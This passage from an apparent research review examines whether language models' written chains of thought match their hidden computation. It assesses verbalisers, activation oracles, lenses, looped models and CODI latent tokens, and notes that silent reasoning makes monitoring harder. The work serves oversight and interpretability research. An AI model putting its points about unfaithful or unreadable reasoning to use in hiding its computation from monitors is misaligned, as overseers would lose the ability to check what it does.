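These descriptions are least reliable about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalisers produced false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about specific details. A description might correctly identify a subtraction problem about eggs but give the wrong intermediate result, and we need to know whether that result is 9, 7 or 32 to tell two valid solutions apart.

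The reconstruction score doesn't solve this. With an FVE of 0.7, the description fails to account for 30 percent of the variation in the hidden states, which could include the value that distinguishes the solutions. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might recognise the problem and fill in a common solution. One could write two descriptions that differ only in the solution and see which gives the better reconstruction, though this would be a weak test for a single hidden state. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy.

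They trust a statement more when it recurs at neighbouring tokens, because true statements recur there more often than false ones. This helps with a long text, but a CODI model has only six latent tokens, and an intermediate result may be readable at just one or two of them.

Activation oracles answer questions about a hidden state. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training them on about a million examples, with hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a model. A researcher can ask an oracle whether the model added 3 and 4, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points, and that the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites safety tests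 in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

An activation oracle's description may omit a solution that the hidden state represents, so an omission is only weak evidence that the solution is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an oracle can put into words.

The oracle's training examples also matter for comparing text with computation. In the recipe from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 5 percent of the examples ask the oracle to predict the next step of a written chain of thought. An oracle trained mainly on such examples would learn to report what the model is about to write. For 36 + 59, it might describe the carried 1 and miss the estimate of 92.

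iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describes a related difficulty in a small experiment. The author trained an oracle on the latent tokens of a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B and found the oracle's readings "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle output 72, the final answer to the problem. The author attributes this to the training tasks, which all involved the final answer. The oracle may have done the last step itself, since CODI's latent tokens usually hold only the earlier results. The notes are informal and give no accuracy figures, so they are weak evidence of how well a better oracle would do. But they illustrate how easily an oracle can learn to solve the problem from the vectors without describing the solution in them.

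Single-token methods are also improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, the method that Wang and Reid applied to looped models. It fits a separate translation to each cluster of hidden states and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. It may be more useful for finding a 9 or a 32 than a method that produces fluent sentences.

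The need for tools that turn a model's internal activity into text is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses these tools for monitoring, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

### Which of the two is the reasoning?

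If the text and the computation can differ, researchers have to decide which one to study. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues for the hidden states and compares three hypotheses:

| What mainly produces the gains from reasoning | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| The hidden states | Changing them alters the reasoning, even when the text is missing or unfaithful |
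| The content of the written steps | Changing a written step changes the answer, and meaningless text of equal length doesn't help as much |
| The extra computation, in any form | Other ways of spending the same amount of computation work about as well |

There is some evidence for each explanation. Written steps clearly matter when a system forces the answer to depend on them, for instance by passing them to a separate solver. Wang supports the extra-computation explanation by citing experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written steps on some tasks. The case for hidden states rests on experiments in which these states revealed whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing, and on others in which adjusting a few internal features improved reasoning without written steps.

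Wang concludes that hidden states should be the default object of study, but accepts that the other explanations fit some tasks better. As Wang acknowledges, the studies behind this argument often change several things at once. For example, Wang counts Coconut's success on search problems as evidence for hidden-state reasoning, but a pause model, which gets extra positions but no feedback, does about as well on ProsQA. That result fits the third hypothesis at least as well as the first.

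The first two hypotheses are also hard to separate completely. A model computes every written step from its hidden states, then uses that step as input when computing later hidden states. So in a long calculation, the written 9 and the hidden 9 may be two stages of the same process. Wang's proposal to match the amount of computation and change only one factor at a time would help separate the hypotheses.

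Given a clear result in favor of hidden states, we would know to look for the 9, 7, 13 or 32 in the vectors instead of the text. We would still not know which of them the model used, which is the main question for a problem with several solutions.

### Whether a looped model's states are faithful

Looped models might seem to avoid the problem, because they reason in the same states that produce the answer. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro, a looped model trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They report that its successive states agree better with its final outputs than a written chain of thought does, and take this as a sign of greater causal faithfulness.

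The design gives some support to this idea. If M is one pass through the whole stack of layers, four loops produce:

output = head(M(M(M(M(embeddings)))))

Ouro's output depends on the question only through the states at the end of each loop. A model that writes out its steps can also answer directly from the question without using them.

This makes the states necessary for the answer but doesn't show what they encode. Suppose that in the ducks problem, the states after the second loop contain both a 9 and a 32, and the later loops use only the 9. The answer depends on a state that contains both numbers, but only the 9 belongs to the solution the model followed. The formula is the same for either solution.

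Agreement with the final output doesn't show which solution the model followed either. Ouro can stop after any loop, so its training applies the output head after each one and rewards every loop for predicting the same next token. Just before the answer to the ducks problem, every loop learns to predict 18. Readings of 14, 18, 18 and 18 would mostly match the final answer without showing any intermediate result. They would be evidence against a late change of answer, but they would fit all four solutions.

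To find out which solution Ouro uses, an experimenter would have to patch an early-loop value that distinguishes between the solutions. Even finding such a value could be hard, because Wang and Reid's results suggest that which values can be read in Ouro's early loops depends on the lens.

### The same problem in writing and in latent tokens

The networks trained to answer immediately, in writing, or through latent tokens allow a more direct comparison. However, the experiments with them compared accuracy, which doesn't establish whether the modes use the same solution. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the solutions on each problem. If the model writes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 for the ducks problem but its latent tokens show a 32 and no 9, the two modes probably solve it differently.

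Such a difference would mean that the written solution is a poor guide to how the model reasons silently. The written solution could still be faithful, because the model produces the text and the latent tokens in separate runs and could really use the 9 in one and the 32 in the other.

CODI's training doesn't guarantee that the written and internal solutions agree. It matches them only directly before the answer, where any solution that leads to 18 could produce a similar hidden state. Changing the number of eggs left to sell from 9 to 11 in both modes would be a better test. If the answer became 22 each time, both modes would depend on that number. They could still have reached it in different ways, for example by subtracting 3 and 4 separately in the text and their sum in the latent tokens.
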